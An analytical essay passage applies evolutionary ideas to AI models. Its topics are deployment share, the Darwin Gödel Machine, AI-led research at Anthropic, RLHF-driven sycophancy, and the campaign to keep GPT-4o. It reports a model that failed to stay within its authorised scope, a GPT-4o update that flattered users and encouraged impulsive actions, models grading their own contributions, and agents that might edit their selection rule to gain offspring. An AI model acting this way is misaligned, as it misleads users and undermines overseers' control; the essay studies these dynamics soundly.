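Boudry and Friederich use the cocker spaniel to show how far apart the two senses of "selfish" are. People bred cocker spaniels because they found them cute. One could also say that the dogs' genes cleverly tricked breeders into copying them by building dogs with floppy ears and fluffy fur. This is not strictly false, since the genes did spread that way, but it adds nothing to the plain explanation. Nor does it show that spaniels are selfish, since an affectionate, obedient dog may carry very successful genes. They conclude that talk of selfish replicators mainly helps where no intentional agent is doing the selecting.

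Biologists and philosophers disagree about whether to talk this way. Godfrey-Smith objects to treating genes as agents with agendas because the habit leads people to see plots and strategies behind every evolutionary outcome. Dennett replies that asking who benefits is central to evolutionary thinking. He adds that Godfrey-Smith's book gives no example of a biologist whom the habit misled, and that Godfrey-Smith slips into it himself when he writes of cells whose activities a higher level "suppressed". Boudry and Friederich's rule seems a sensible compromise, but unconscious selection is a hard case for it. An owner may choose to keep the puppy with the most appealing face, but he has not chosen which faces appeal to him, so the gene's point of view may explain something that his intentions do not.

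Selection can favour behaviour that harms others even in things with no motives. Here, a selfish trait in a program or model is one that spreads its bearer's copies at others' expense. The shortened code of Tierra's parasites was selfish because it spread at the expense of their hosts. A spaniel's ears also spread its genes, but they aren't selfish in this sense, because the breeder wanted them and willingly paid to feed the dog.

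### Domesticated does not mean safe

Breeders can select for dangerous traits as well as against selfish ones. Boudry and Friederich give the example of fighting dogs such as pit bull terriers and rottweilers, whose ancestors people chose for viciousness, at least towards other animals and strangers. Humans controlled their reproduction, so these dogs are as domesticated as spaniels, yet some are a serious danger even to their owners. People who control an animal's reproduction can shape its traits, but the result depends on which traits they want.

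A breeder with harmless aims can also produce something harmful. Darwin noted that people can select only for external, visible traits, and that changing one part of an organism tends to change others. Boudry and Friederich report that new potato varieties often turned out to be poisonous because crossing plants for other qualities had reactivated a dormant gene.

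## Deployment share as a measure of fitness

A biologist can measure fitness by counting offspring. For AI models, the simplest substitute is deployment share, the fraction of running instances, or of queries served, that one model accounts for. An instance is one copy of a model's weights loaded onto chips to answer requests. If 40 of a developer's 100 instances run the same model, that model's deployment share is 40%.

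Counting instances and counting queries can give very different deployment shares. Suppose a developer runs a large model on 80 machines that each answer 10 queries a second, and a small model on 20 machines that each answer 80. The large model runs on 80% of the machines but answers only a third of the queries.

Counts of public use also exclude the copies that developers run for themselves. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that in August 2026 about 30,000 agents (models that work through long tasks using software tools) were active at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform.

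### Has a model with more machines reproduced?

When demand for a model rises, the developer's software loads the same weights onto more machines. Each new instance could count as an offspring, as when a bacterium divides, or the model could count as one thing that has grown, like an aspen grove whose roots send up more trunks.

A running instance is more like a skin cell than an egg cell, because it leaves no descendants in the next generation of models. It answers requests until the developer shuts it down, and normally nothing that happens to it changes the weights the next instance loads. Developers may train a later model on records of conversations, but they choose the records, and producing a useful record does not lead to more copies of that instance.

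Instances of one model load identical weights, so selection can act only between different models. The replicator equation applies there as usual, with *w* as the number of a model's instances next month for each one running now. If a developer replaces 5,000 of an old model's 10,000 instances with instances of a new model, the old model's *w* is 0.5, the same as for a bacterial population that lost half its members. But the developer still has the old model's weights and could restore all 10,000 instances the next morning.

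A larger deployment share usually means a developer has scaled a model up. Whether the model has reproduced depends on what the developer builds next.

### One turn of the developer's cycle

Developers create variation by training candidate versions with different data, settings and feedback, and they may also compare snapshots from a single run. Most of these differences are deliberate, unlike the bit flips in Tierra, though nobody can predict all their effects. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry discusses a paper by Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry, who find cycles of variation and selection at several levels of AI development, from the instructions that steer a model to whole models. Boudry considers this domesticated evolution, because humans define the benchmarks and control reproduction at each stage.

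The developer then evaluates the candidates. Some tests produce a number, much like a genetic algorithm's score. Others call for judgement, such as whether a model's tone is pleasant or a small gain is worth the extra computing cost. The developer therefore sometimes resembles Darwin's methodical breeder and sometimes his pointer owner, who simply kept the dogs he liked.

A candidate model can have willing customers and still have no public deployment share. Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because in internal tests the model had not reliably stayed within the scope that OpenAI authorised. This is strong evidence of imposed fitness at the release step, since the developer rejected a finished model for a trait that might not have stopped it from selling. But it is a single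 decision, made after OpenAI's agents had caused public incidents that summer, so it may not show what developers do without public scrutiny.

A developer that shelves a model's release can still use the model internally. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi quotes Peter Wildeford's remark that AI companies have unreleased models more powerful than the ones they sell. Such a model can do a lot of work and influence later development without any outside users.

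For a released model, most copying happens after release. The developer sets a price, which affects demand, and may use a router, a program that sends each incoming query to one of several models. If the developer sets the router to send easy questions to a cheaper model, that model's deployment share rises even though no customer asked for it. The number of copies therefore depends partly on what customers want and partly on the developer's rules.

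Retirement removes a model from service, generally on a date the developer announces in advance so that customers can move their software to another model. It is milder than removal by Tierra's reaper, which freed a program's memory for other programs to overwrite. In November 2025 Anthropic committed to keep the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists. A retired model therefore has a deployment share of zero but some chance of revival, like a seed in a seed bank.

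Heredity occurs when a developer builds a model's successor. The new model may start from the old one's weights and so inherit much of what the old one learned. If the developer trains it from scratch, it may still inherit the data, the training methods, the tests and sometimes text that the old model wrote. Methods also pass between companies when staff change jobs and researchers publish, so a model can inherit from competitors' models as well as from its own predecessors.

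Deployment share is a weak measure of a model's fitness because copying and heredity happen at separate steps. A bacterium that divides twice as often has twice as many chances to leave descendants, but a model on 50,000 machines has no more chances than a model on ten. The developer decides which model to build on and could start from a shelved candidate that never served a customer. Deployment share still influences later models indirectly, because sales pay for the next training run and developers tend to keep popular features.

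### Automated breeding in the Darwin Gödel Machine

Researchers have automated much of this cycle on a small scale. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which coding agents rewrite their own software. Each agent consists of a language model and a surrounding program that gives the model tools and instructions. The model's weights stay fixed, so evolution acts only on the surrounding program.

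The name refers to Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical system that would rewrite itself only after proving that the change was beneficial. Such proofs are impossible in practice, so Zhang and colleagues replaced them with tests. Their system starts with an archive containing one simple agent, which can run commands and edit files, and repeats these steps:

1. A fixed routine picks a parent from the archive. An agent's chance of selection rises roughly in proportion to its benchmark score and falls with the number of working children it already has. No agent's chance ever reaches zero.
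2. The system has the parent examine the logs of its own benchmark attempts and propose one new feature.
3. The parent writes that feature into a copy of its own code, which becomes a new agent.
4. The system tests the new agent, first on 10 coding tasks and then, if it passes, on more. Agents that run and can still edit code enter the archive. The system discards the rest.

One benchmark was SWE-bench, which asks an agent to fix problems in existing software projects, and the other was Polyglot, a set of tasks in several programming languages. Over 80 rounds, the best agent's SWE-bench score climbed from 20% to 50%. On the 50 Polyglot tasks that guided the run, the best score started at 14% and ended at 38%. On the full Polyglot benchmark, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The smaller gain is expected, since the best agent was chosen by its score on the 50 tasks.

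The improvements were mostly better tools and procedures. For example, the system evolved an editor that could replace part of a file instead of the whole file, and agents that attempted a task several times and chose the best result. These changes also helped other models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was not used in the run, the starting agent scored 19.0% on SWE-bench and the evolved one scored 59.5%. The gains transferred unevenly between benchmarks. The agent evolved on SWE-bench doubled the starting score on Polyglot, to 28.9%, while the one evolved on Polyglot reached only 24.5% on SWE-bench, 4.5 points above the starting score.

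Zhang and colleagues also ran the system with parts removed. When only the original agent did the editing, progress slowed after the early rounds. When the system kept only the latest agent instead of an archive, one bad change made later improvements harder. In the full system, two ancestors of the eventual winner had scored below their parents, so a rule of always keeping the best agent would have dropped them.

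Müller, Steels and Szathmáry see the Darwin Gödel Machine as a sign that AI development is moving closer to evolution without human control. Boudry disagrees because humans chose the benchmarks that largely determine which agents have offspring. He likens the system to a corn breeder and Tierra to bacteria evolving under antibiotics. He credits this comparison to Claude, Anthropic's model.

Boudry is right about the score, but one part of the design resembles Tierra. An agent that loses the ability to edit code leaves no offspring, regardless of anyone's judgment. This filter only determines which agents can enter the archive. The benchmark determines which members get more offspring, and the agents cannot alter the benchmark or the routine that picks parents.

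Some later systems give agents more influence. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), Hyperagents and Gödel Agent also make the procedure for modifying agents editable. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search by the productivity of an agent's clade (the agent and its descendants). This is closer to biological fitness, but researchers still wrote the measure. The worrying change would be letting an agent edit the rule for picking parents. It could then gain offspring without coding any better, much as the 36-instruction program in Tierra gained processor time by reserving memory it left empty.

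### When the breeder is selected too

Developers choose the standards for scoring their models, but a developer that keeps shelving models that customers want may run short of money, while a rival that releases them grows. If so, the developers that eventually remain in business will be those whose standards were profitable, and nobody will have chosen those standards for the industry as a whole. This is probably the best objection to the claim that AI models are under imposed selection.

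The economist Armen Alchian made the general argument in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950). He argued that managers facing uncertainty cannot maximise profit, as economists commonly assumed, because any decision could lead to many different results. Firms' actual profits determine which of them survive, whether those profits came from skill or luck. He imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on roads picked at random, when only one road has petrol stations. Before long, everyone still driving is on that road. An economist who knows which road has petrol can predict this without knowing anything about the drivers.

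Alchian compared imitation to heredity, innovation to mutation, and positive profit to natural selection. Although most managers want profit, the selection is implicit because nobody scores all the firms and has the best ones copied.

Suppose two developers start with equal numbers of running instances. Developer C releases only models that stay within their authorised scope, and developer D does not check. If C doubles its instances every year and D multiplies its own by 2.5, D has 71% of the total after four years. Models that stay within scope have fallen from half of all instances to 29%, although neither developer has changed its standards or lost control of any model. The example assumes that caution slows growth. If customers would pay more for models that stay within scope, the shares would move the other way.

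Critics of Alchian doubted that firms evolve as the analogy requires. Edith Penrose, in *Biological Analogies in the Theory of the Firm* (1952), objected that the analogy neglects human motives, since the people who run firms, unlike genes, can foresee trouble and act on it. Sidney Winter, in *Economic "Natural Selection" and the Theory of the Firm* (1964), pointed out that profit can favour a way of behaving only if firms stick to it. A firm that grew because of a lucky decision may decide differently next year, and its growth then does not spread the decision that caused it.

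Both criticisms apply strongly to AI developers. Only a handful of companies train the most capable models, so chance could play a large part in which ones lead. Their managers can rewrite release rules within months, and investors have kept several of them growing regardless of profit. Like the empires in Boudry and Friederich's marginal cases, AI developers also grow without clearly producing offspring. Selection among AI firms probably exists, but it looks too weak and recent to have shaped their standards much by eliminating firms.

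However, competition can work faster when managers anticipate its effects. A manager who sees a rival gain customers may loosen a standard long before the company is in danger. Selection on models is still imposed in this case, because a person changed the score, although they did so in response to competition.

Selection can therefore be imposed on models and implicit among firms at the same time. Dairy farming works this way. Farmers breed cows for milk, and farms that produce too little go out of business without anyone ranking them, but the cows remain domesticated. Boudry similarly attributes the harm from products such as cigarettes designed to be addictive to human aims like profit instead of blind evolution. Developers thus control the reproduction of models, but the traits models will have in ten years remain uncertain because competition may change what developers select for.

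### Do models help to select their successors?

AI models now do part of the work of building and testing AI models. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. An automated Claude reviewer also reads proposed changes before they enter the codebase.

Anthropic published a broader figure in September in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which proposes that developers report how much of their AI research AI performs, how well they oversee their agents, and how they divide their computing power. Anthropic measured the amount of research that AI performs on a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI, which had used it to rate, from 0 to 5, how far current AI could automate more than sixty research tasks. On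 Anthropic's version, level 0 means no AI involvement. At level 3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At level 4 it "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a human supervises, and at level 5 it works alone.

Claude led 26% of the work by August, up from less than 1% in February, and at least collaborated on more than 90%. It reached level 5 in nothing that Anthropic measured. (The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, a Reuters story, puts the starting point at 1% in March, which makes little difference.)

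Anthropic's estimate that Claude leads 26% of its AI R&D work has several weaknesses. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) describes how Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its July work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into 542 categories at different levels of detail. Claude then studied how staff and AI carried out the tasks, and a separate copy of Claude assigned the ratings, so the model was rating its own contribution. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that Anthropic acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work and the lack of a standard method across companies.

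Outside reviewers have had some access. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found in May that an earlier Anthropic staff survey gave little evidence about risk, partly because its sample was small and its questions were coarse. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Zvi reports that METR, in a wider investigation, estimated that AI capabilities were advancing about twice as fast (range 1.3 to 3 times) as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI's own research work probably caused most of the increase.

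Readers cannot check much of the reasoning behind that estimate. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

Even exact figures for speed or AI-led work would not show who selects, because a model could write all the code for its successor while people still decided what to build and which candidate to release. Evidence about choices is more relevant, but there is less of it. Anthropic took 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had taken a wrong approach and asked models what they would have done next. A separate Claude, which could see how each session ended, preferred the model's suggestion to the human's 51% of the time for the best model of November 2025 and 64% for the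 best model of April 2026. This suggests that newer models choose better next steps than older ones. It does not show that Claude has better judgement than Anthropic's researchers, because Anthropic picked moments where the human's choice had room for improvement.

In another project, Claude agents worked on whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Anthropic measured how much of the gap they closed between the weak supervisor's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. The agents closed 97% of the gap, while two human researchers had closed about 23% in a week. The agents designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rubric, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-scale models. OpenAI similarly describes its automated "research intern" as a system that carries out well-defined tasks under human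 direction. The company aims to have an automated researcher, still under human supervision, by March 2028.

People therefore still set the main measure of success, but models have begun to apply it. Claude judges whether coding sessions succeeded, which research step was better, and how much of the work Claude did. If a grader favoured answers written in its own style, successors with that style would score higher, and the style could persist without anyone having wanted it. Darwin's pigeon fanciers changed their taste as their birds changed, but people did all the judging there, whereas models would do some of it here. Anthropic's published figures do not measure whether this happens.

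Human review is also limited. Mint reports that an automated monitor checks every action by Anthropic's research and engineering agents before it takes effect. In August, it blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions. A second system flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of those reach a person. Anthropic plans to give independent evaluators access comparable to that of its internal risk assessment teams.

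### The five tests

The table applies the five tests of control to models, to the Darwin Gödel Machine and to AI firms.

| | Who fixes the measure of success? | Who does the copying? | Who supplies the resources? | Who can end a lineage? | Can the selected things change their selector? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A model in a developer's cycle | The developer, by tests and judgement, under pressure from customers and rivals | The developer's software, and agents that pass work to other agents | The developer, from sales and investors' money | The developer, while it holds the only copies of the weights | In part: models write code and grade work, but people choose the goals |
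| Darwin Gödel Machine | The researchers, by coding benchmarks | A fixed routine picks the parent, which writes the changes | The researchers | The researchers, and a filter that discards agents unable to edit code | No: the benchmarks and the selection routine are out of reach |
| AI firms | Nobody | Nobody copies a whole firm, but rivals imitate its methods | Customers and investors | Losses, investors who withdraw, and governments | Yes: firms can change what customers want and what laws allow |

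A model is copied more like a delivery route in a genetic algorithm than like a dog, because its weights are a file that does nothing until a program loads it. The comparison is less exact for agents that can run code and pass work to other agents, since some new instances now start when another instance requests them. At present, this happens on the developer's machines and within limits the developer sets.

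A developer can end a lineage only if it alone holds the weights. OpenAI could keep GPT-6.1 Astra from the public because it had not released the model. If it had published the weights, shelving the model would have ended only OpenAI's own use of it.

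## User adoption as a measure of fitness

A model's adoption is the number of people who choose to use it, or its share of all users. It differs from deployment share, which measures how much of a model a developer runs.

Users choose AI models for different reasons. One wants code that runs, another wants company, and a third uses whatever an employer has paid for. Their combined choices rank the models, much as an experimenter's score would, but nobody set the criteria, and perhaps no single user would agree with them.

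The closest precedent is Darwin's unconscious selection, in which an owner of pointers kept the dogs he liked without planning a breed. But the owner decided which dogs mated, whereas users only choose among finished models and developers build the next ones. Users are also far more numerous. Most personal quirks cancel out among millions of people, but a slight preference that most of them share does not, and it can change which models gain users.

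A taste for flattery may be such a leaning. Researchers call a model sycophantic when it agrees with or praises users without support from the facts or good judgement. Few people would say they want this from an adviser, so the trait could spread without anyone asking for it.

### Selection by covariance

The Price equation, which the geneticist George Price published in 1970, shows how this can happen. Give each variant of a model a score *z* for some trait. As in the replicator equation, *w* is a variant's growth over one round and *W* is the average growth. If every variant keeps its trait unchanged, the average *z* changes in one round by

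Cov(*w*, *z*) / *W*

Cov(*w*, *z*) is the covariance of growth, *w*, and the trait, *z*. It is the average, over the population, of each variant's difference from the average *w* multiplied by its difference from the average *z*. It is positive when variants with more of the trait tend to grow faster.

Suppose three variants start with equal numbers of users and differ in how much they flatter.

| Variant | Flattery (*z*) | Growth (*w*) | Product of the two distances | Share before | Share after |
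|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0.9 | (−0.3) × (−0.1) = 0.03 | 33.3% | 30.0% |
| B | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0 × 0 = 0 | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| C | 0.8 | 1.1 | 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03 | 33.3% | 36.7% |

The products average 0.02 and *W* is 1.0, so average flattery rises from 0.50 to 0.52. If the growth rates stay the same, it reaches 0.67 after ten rounds. It can't pass 0.8 unless a developer trains a variant more flattering than C.

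The calculation depends only on the growth rates, not the reasons for them. Users might prefer C because it is quick or tells better jokes, and never notice that it flatters them. Average flattery would still rise by 0.02, because C is the most flattering variant.

Price's full equation also has a term for changes between a variant and its successor. If a developer makes every successor 0.05 less flattering than the model it replaces, the average after one round is 0.47 instead of 0.52. A developer who measures flattery can therefore undo the effect of users' choices, while one who trains on users' ratings may reinforce that effect.

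This happens because the same arithmetic also applies during training. Developers commonly use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which they ask people to compare pairs of answers, train a second program to predict which answer people prefer, and use its predictions as a reward when they adjust the model. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyses an idealised version of this procedure, in which the population is all the answers that one model might give to a question, rather than a set of models. Training multiplies the probability of each answer by *e*^(*βr*), where *r* is the answer's reward and *β* sets how strongly training favours answers with higher rewards, and then rescales the probabilities to add up to one.

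Shapira and colleagues prove that the resulting change in any behaviour is its covariance with *e*^(*βr*), divided by the average of *e*^(*βr*). This is Price's term with *e*^(*βr*) as the growth rate. Suppose a user states something false, half of the model's answers agree, and *e*^(*βr*) averages 1.2 for those answers and 0.8 for the ones that correct the user. Training then raises the rate of agreement from 50% to 60%. If 2% of the answers had agreed, the rate would rise only to about 3%, because training has little agreement to amplify in a model that already gives the correct answer almost every time.

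Training against a reward can amplify a model's tendency to agree but can't create it, so Shapira and colleagues look for its source in the people who compare the answers. Rewards that favoured agreement were common in their experiments and shifted the models' behaviour in every set-up. They also work out the smallest correction to the reward that stops flattery from increasing, a penalty on agreement.

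### The update that users liked

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a similar case, an update to GPT-4o, which hundreds of millions of people used through ChatGPT. The company rolled out the update on 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

OpenAI added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers to the training as an extra reward. In its early assessment, this and several other changes each looked beneficial alone, but together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

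OpenAI's tests before the launch looked good. In an A/B test, which compares results from a small group given the new version with those from other users, the group seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but none of them named flattery as the problem, and no test in the launch process measured it. OpenAI weighed the testers' unease against the users' approval and launched the model.

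By Sunday OpenAI could see something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation. On Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. It later committed to blocking launches over personality and behaviour problems, even when A/B tests look good. It had already promised, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

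Imposed and implicit fitness are hard to separate here. OpenAI designed the reward and chose how much weight to give users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, but nobody there had decided that the ratings should favour agreement. The A/B test was a poor safeguard because it measured the same user preferences as the reward, and a model trained to please users in the moment will probably do well on such a test.

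OpenAI corrected the model within five days of starting the rollout, which is good evidence that a developer can overrule its users. But the flattery was blatant enough for the company to notice over a weekend. A rise in flattery of 0.02 per update would be much harder to see, and users would reward it each time with thumbs-up ratings.

### The campaign to keep GPT-4o

Later that year users resisted OpenAI's attempt to retire the same model. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT on the day it launched GPT-5 in August 2025. ITHome's *下架 8 个月，GPT-4o 的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), a Chinese-language history of the campaign, recounts how many users pleaded for the model's return in a question-and-answer session with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Within days OpenAI restored it for paying subscribers.

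The #Keep4o campaigners had various reasons. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) finds that 27% of the 1,482 posts it analyses expressed a relationship with the model, such as companionship. Other users had built their work around GPT-4o and lost access to it without notice, or argued that paying customers should be able to choose their own tools. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) covers roughly 57,000 posts. About 30% described experiences with GPT-4o or views of how OpenAI had behaved, 11% organised the campaign itself, and 10% concerned users' rights and the governance of AI.

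*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) uses research on companion chatbots to interpret the protest as grief over a broken attachment rather than a reasoned complaint about lost abilities. That fits some of the posts, but it is too simple for a business whose carefully tuned procedures stopped working overnight. Like the attached users, such a business had a reason to defend the model, but its reason did not depend on being fond of it.

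The restoration lasted about six months. In September 2025 users noticed that ChatGPT was sending emotional or sensitive messages to a different model even when they had selected GPT-4o. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, explained this as a safety measure, and OpenAI kept it despite a petition. OpenAI (2026) announced on 29 January that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, because most usage had moved to GPT-5.2 and only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day.

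Campaigners disputed what the 0.1% figure meant. A petition described by ITHome argued that ChatGPT had been switching people to GPT-5 automatically for months, and that free users could not select GPT-4o at all. The objection is fair because the figure counts people who actively picked an old model over the default, and doesn't show how many would have kept GPT-4o if it had been the default.

OpenAI went ahead with the retirement, and its *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* confirms the date. About thirty people held a vigil outside its San Francisco headquarters on 28 February, with hundreds of paper cranes. By October 2026 the oldest petition had 23,930 signatures, while the petition that disputed the 0.1% figure and asked for the weights had 472. In July a coalition led by an Austrian digital rights group asked OpenAI to publish the weights, or at least to promise not to delete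 them. ITHome reports no reply.

GPT-4o remained available for a time through the API, OpenAI's paid interface for software developers. OpenAI scheduled the original May 2024 version to shut down on 23 October 2026. It now lists 14 January 2027 as the shutdown date for the other two dated versions and recommends GPT-6 Luna instead.

The campaign postponed the model's retirement but did not prevent it. It may have had a more lasting effect on GPT-4o's successors. OpenAI stated that feedback from the model's admirers "directly shaped" GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which gained a revised personality and settings for warmth and enthusiasm. Shortly before the shutdown, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* that some users were trying to preserve the model's manner themselves. Traits that users loved could thus pass to other models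 after OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o.

### Do people prefer flattering models?

Campaigners are self-selected, so experiments are a better guide to what users in general reward. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) ran two in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*. In one, 804 participants imagined a dispute in which online readers had judged them to be in the wrong, and read an AI reply that sided either with them or with the readers. In the other, 800 participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a version of GPT-4o.

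People rated the flattering replies 9% higher in quality in both experiments. They also trusted the flattering model more and said they were 13% more likely to use it again for similar questions. The flattery made them more certain that they had been right, and it reduced their willingness to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship by 28% in the imagined disputes and 10% in the real ones.

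The live experiment exaggerates the appeal of flattery because Cheng and colleagues instructed the flattering model to treat the user's actions as justified and the other model to treat them as unjustified. The result shows that people prefer support to criticism, which is less surprising than a preference for flattery over balanced advice would be.

In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked briefly to a flattering, a neutral and a challenging model, then chose which they would most want to keep talking to. The flattering model received 54.6% of the choices, compared with the third expected by chance. People who chose it often felt that it understood them best or was easiest to talk to, but they were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice. Many of them may therefore have chosen it because it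 was easy to talk to, with flattery as a by-product.

Other experiments point the opposite way. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), participants did not know which chatbot they had, and if anything they disliked a version more flattering than the baseline. They also preferred GPT-5.2 to GPT-4o, asking for it 5.6 percentage points more often, although the campaigners had found GPT-4o's successors cold. The researchers consider this consistent with companies having already tuned their models to the amount of flattery users like.

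*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) compares an objective persona, an ordinary baseline, a mildly flattering persona, and a strongly flattering one. Participants felt least respected by the objective persona, which averaged 3.66, compared with 4.47 for the strongly flattering one. But the baseline scored highest for satisfaction (4.41) and trust (4.26), compared with 3.76 and 3.73 for the objective persona. People exchanged about the same number of messages with all four, so higher approval did not lead to longer conversations.

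These results are compatible if users most like a moderate level of agreeableness, somewhere near that of current commercial models. That level isn't neutral, since Cheng and colleagues found that the 11 models they tested affirmed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. If growth peaks in the middle, users' choices would hold flattery steady instead of continually raising it. If variants A and C have growth factors of 0.95 and B has 1.1, the covariance is zero, unlike in the first example, and average flattery stays at 0.50 while B gains users from both A and C.

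A stable level of flattery could still be a selfish trait. If a model gains users by telling them they were right when they owed someone an apology, it spreads at the expense of that person, who never gets the apology and has no say in which model the user picks.

### How readily users switch

Users' preferences can select between models only if people act on them. The best data come from OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests to models from many developers and makes changing model easy. *Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025), an early analysis of that marketplace, found that use of a new model rose fast and levelled off within weeks. Some releases mainly attracted new users, while others took users from rivals. Many apps also used several models at once, so one model's gain need not mean another lost a customer.

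Open models did not at first win most of the market, despite their low prices and good performance. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) cites a study showing that closed models, whose developers keep the weights private, handled roughly 80% of the tokens (short pieces of text, often parts of words) on OpenRouter between May and September 2025. Closed models cost $1.86 per million tokens on average, compared with $0.23 for open models, which reached about 90% of the closed models' performance.

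By July 2026, closed models from the four leading US laboratories handled only 23% of the traffic. This figure is not quite comparable with the earlier one, which includes all closed models, but the fall is still large. Those laboratories' total usage on OpenRouter kept growing over the period, but cheaper rivals grew faster. In the replicator equation, differences in growth rate determine how shares change.

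Switching is harder for people who use a chatbot directly than for an app on OpenRouter. Their chat history and the personal details the service has learned don't move easily to a competitor. Many also use whichever model the service selects. GPT-4o's decline to 0.1% followed a change of default, so it reflects OpenAI's settings at least as much as users' tastes. Adoption probably measures preferences best where switching is easiest, but the people with the strongest attachments use services where switching is harder.

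### Who does the selecting?

Adoption looks like implicit fitness when one considers the model's success rather than anyone's intentions. VentureBeat's *OpenAI is ending API access to fan-favorite GPT-4o model in February 2026* (2025) reports some researchers' argument that training on human feedback made GPT-4o soothing, that people used it more because it soothed them, and that the more they used it, the more likely they were to demand that OpenAI keep it. This made it look as if the model were defending itself through its users. An OpenAI researcher who posts as Roon saw the users' campaign to keep the model as evidence that it was unsafe. He said he hoped it would die soon, though he later apologised for the wording.

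Selection for user attachment requires no motive. A model is harder to retire when people grow attached to it, and in August 2025 users' attachment led a developer to reverse a retirement. Nobody had listed attachment among the qualities they wanted. This resembles people choosing the most appealing puppy, except that thousands of users can also petition to keep a model.

But people do all the choosing, and users can choose only from the models a developer decides to offer. OpenAI withdrew the flattering update while many users liked it, routed sensitive conversations away from GPT-4o against users' wishes, and retired the model over their protests. OpenAI also decided to make later models warmer. On this view, users' preferences are one input to a developer's decisions, as puppy buyers' preferences are to a breeder's, and the developer can override them.

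The events favour the breeder's side for any single model, since users only delayed losing it. I would give users' influence more weight over a longer period, because a developer that vetoes what people like has to notice the trait first, then accept some loss of goodwill, and may have to do so again with each new model. Users reward the trait every day without effort. People dispute whether millions of separate choosers count as a crowd of breeders or as something closer to an ecology, but either way the developer's veto keeps a popular trait from spreading.

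The five tests of control give mixed results when users select models. The marketplace differs from a single developer's service mainly in who can offer an alternative.

| | Who fixes the measure of success? | Who does the copying? | Who supplies the resources? | Who can end a lineage? | Can the selected things change their selector? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A model in one developer's chatbot | Nobody for adoption as a whole, though the developer decides how much users' ratings count in training | The developer's software | Users through subscriptions, and the developer | The developer, even against users' wishes | Yes: a model can change users' judgement and win their loyalty |
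| A model on an open marketplace | Nobody, though price and performance weigh heavily | The companies that host the model | Customers, who pay for each use | Its developer if the weights are private, otherwise nobody outright | In part: customers can build around a model, but can also leave easily |

Models differ from dogs most clearly on the last test, because a chatbot talks to the people who choose it. In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, participants called the flattering model objective and fair about as often as other participants called the critical one that. Users can't select against flattery if they can't distinguish it from impartial advice.

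A developer's power to end a lineage can extend to versions that customers have fine-tuned. For example, OpenAI shuts down versions of GPT-4o fine-tuned on its platform on the same schedule as the base model.

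## Derivative fine-tunes as offspring

When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can make a new model from them. This derivative resembles an offspring more closely than a running instance does, because it starts as a copy of its parent, its maker changes it, and others can make further derivatives from it.

People make derivatives in several ways. Fine-tuning continues the parent's training on new data, such as legal questions or French conversations. An adapter is a small file of extra weights that changes the parent's behaviour when loaded with it, without altering the parent's own weights. Merging combines the weights of two or more models, for example by averaging them. Quantisation compresses a model by storing each weight less precisely, so that the model fits on cheaper hardware.

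The main place to share derivatives is Hugging Face, a website that hosts model files. In March, Hugging Face (2026) counted more than 113,000 derivatives of Qwen, a model family from the Chinese company Alibaba. A later report by the company, which Constellation Research quotes, put the number at 151,448, with 180 to 210 new ones a day in the first seven months of 2026.

### A family tree of 1.86 million models

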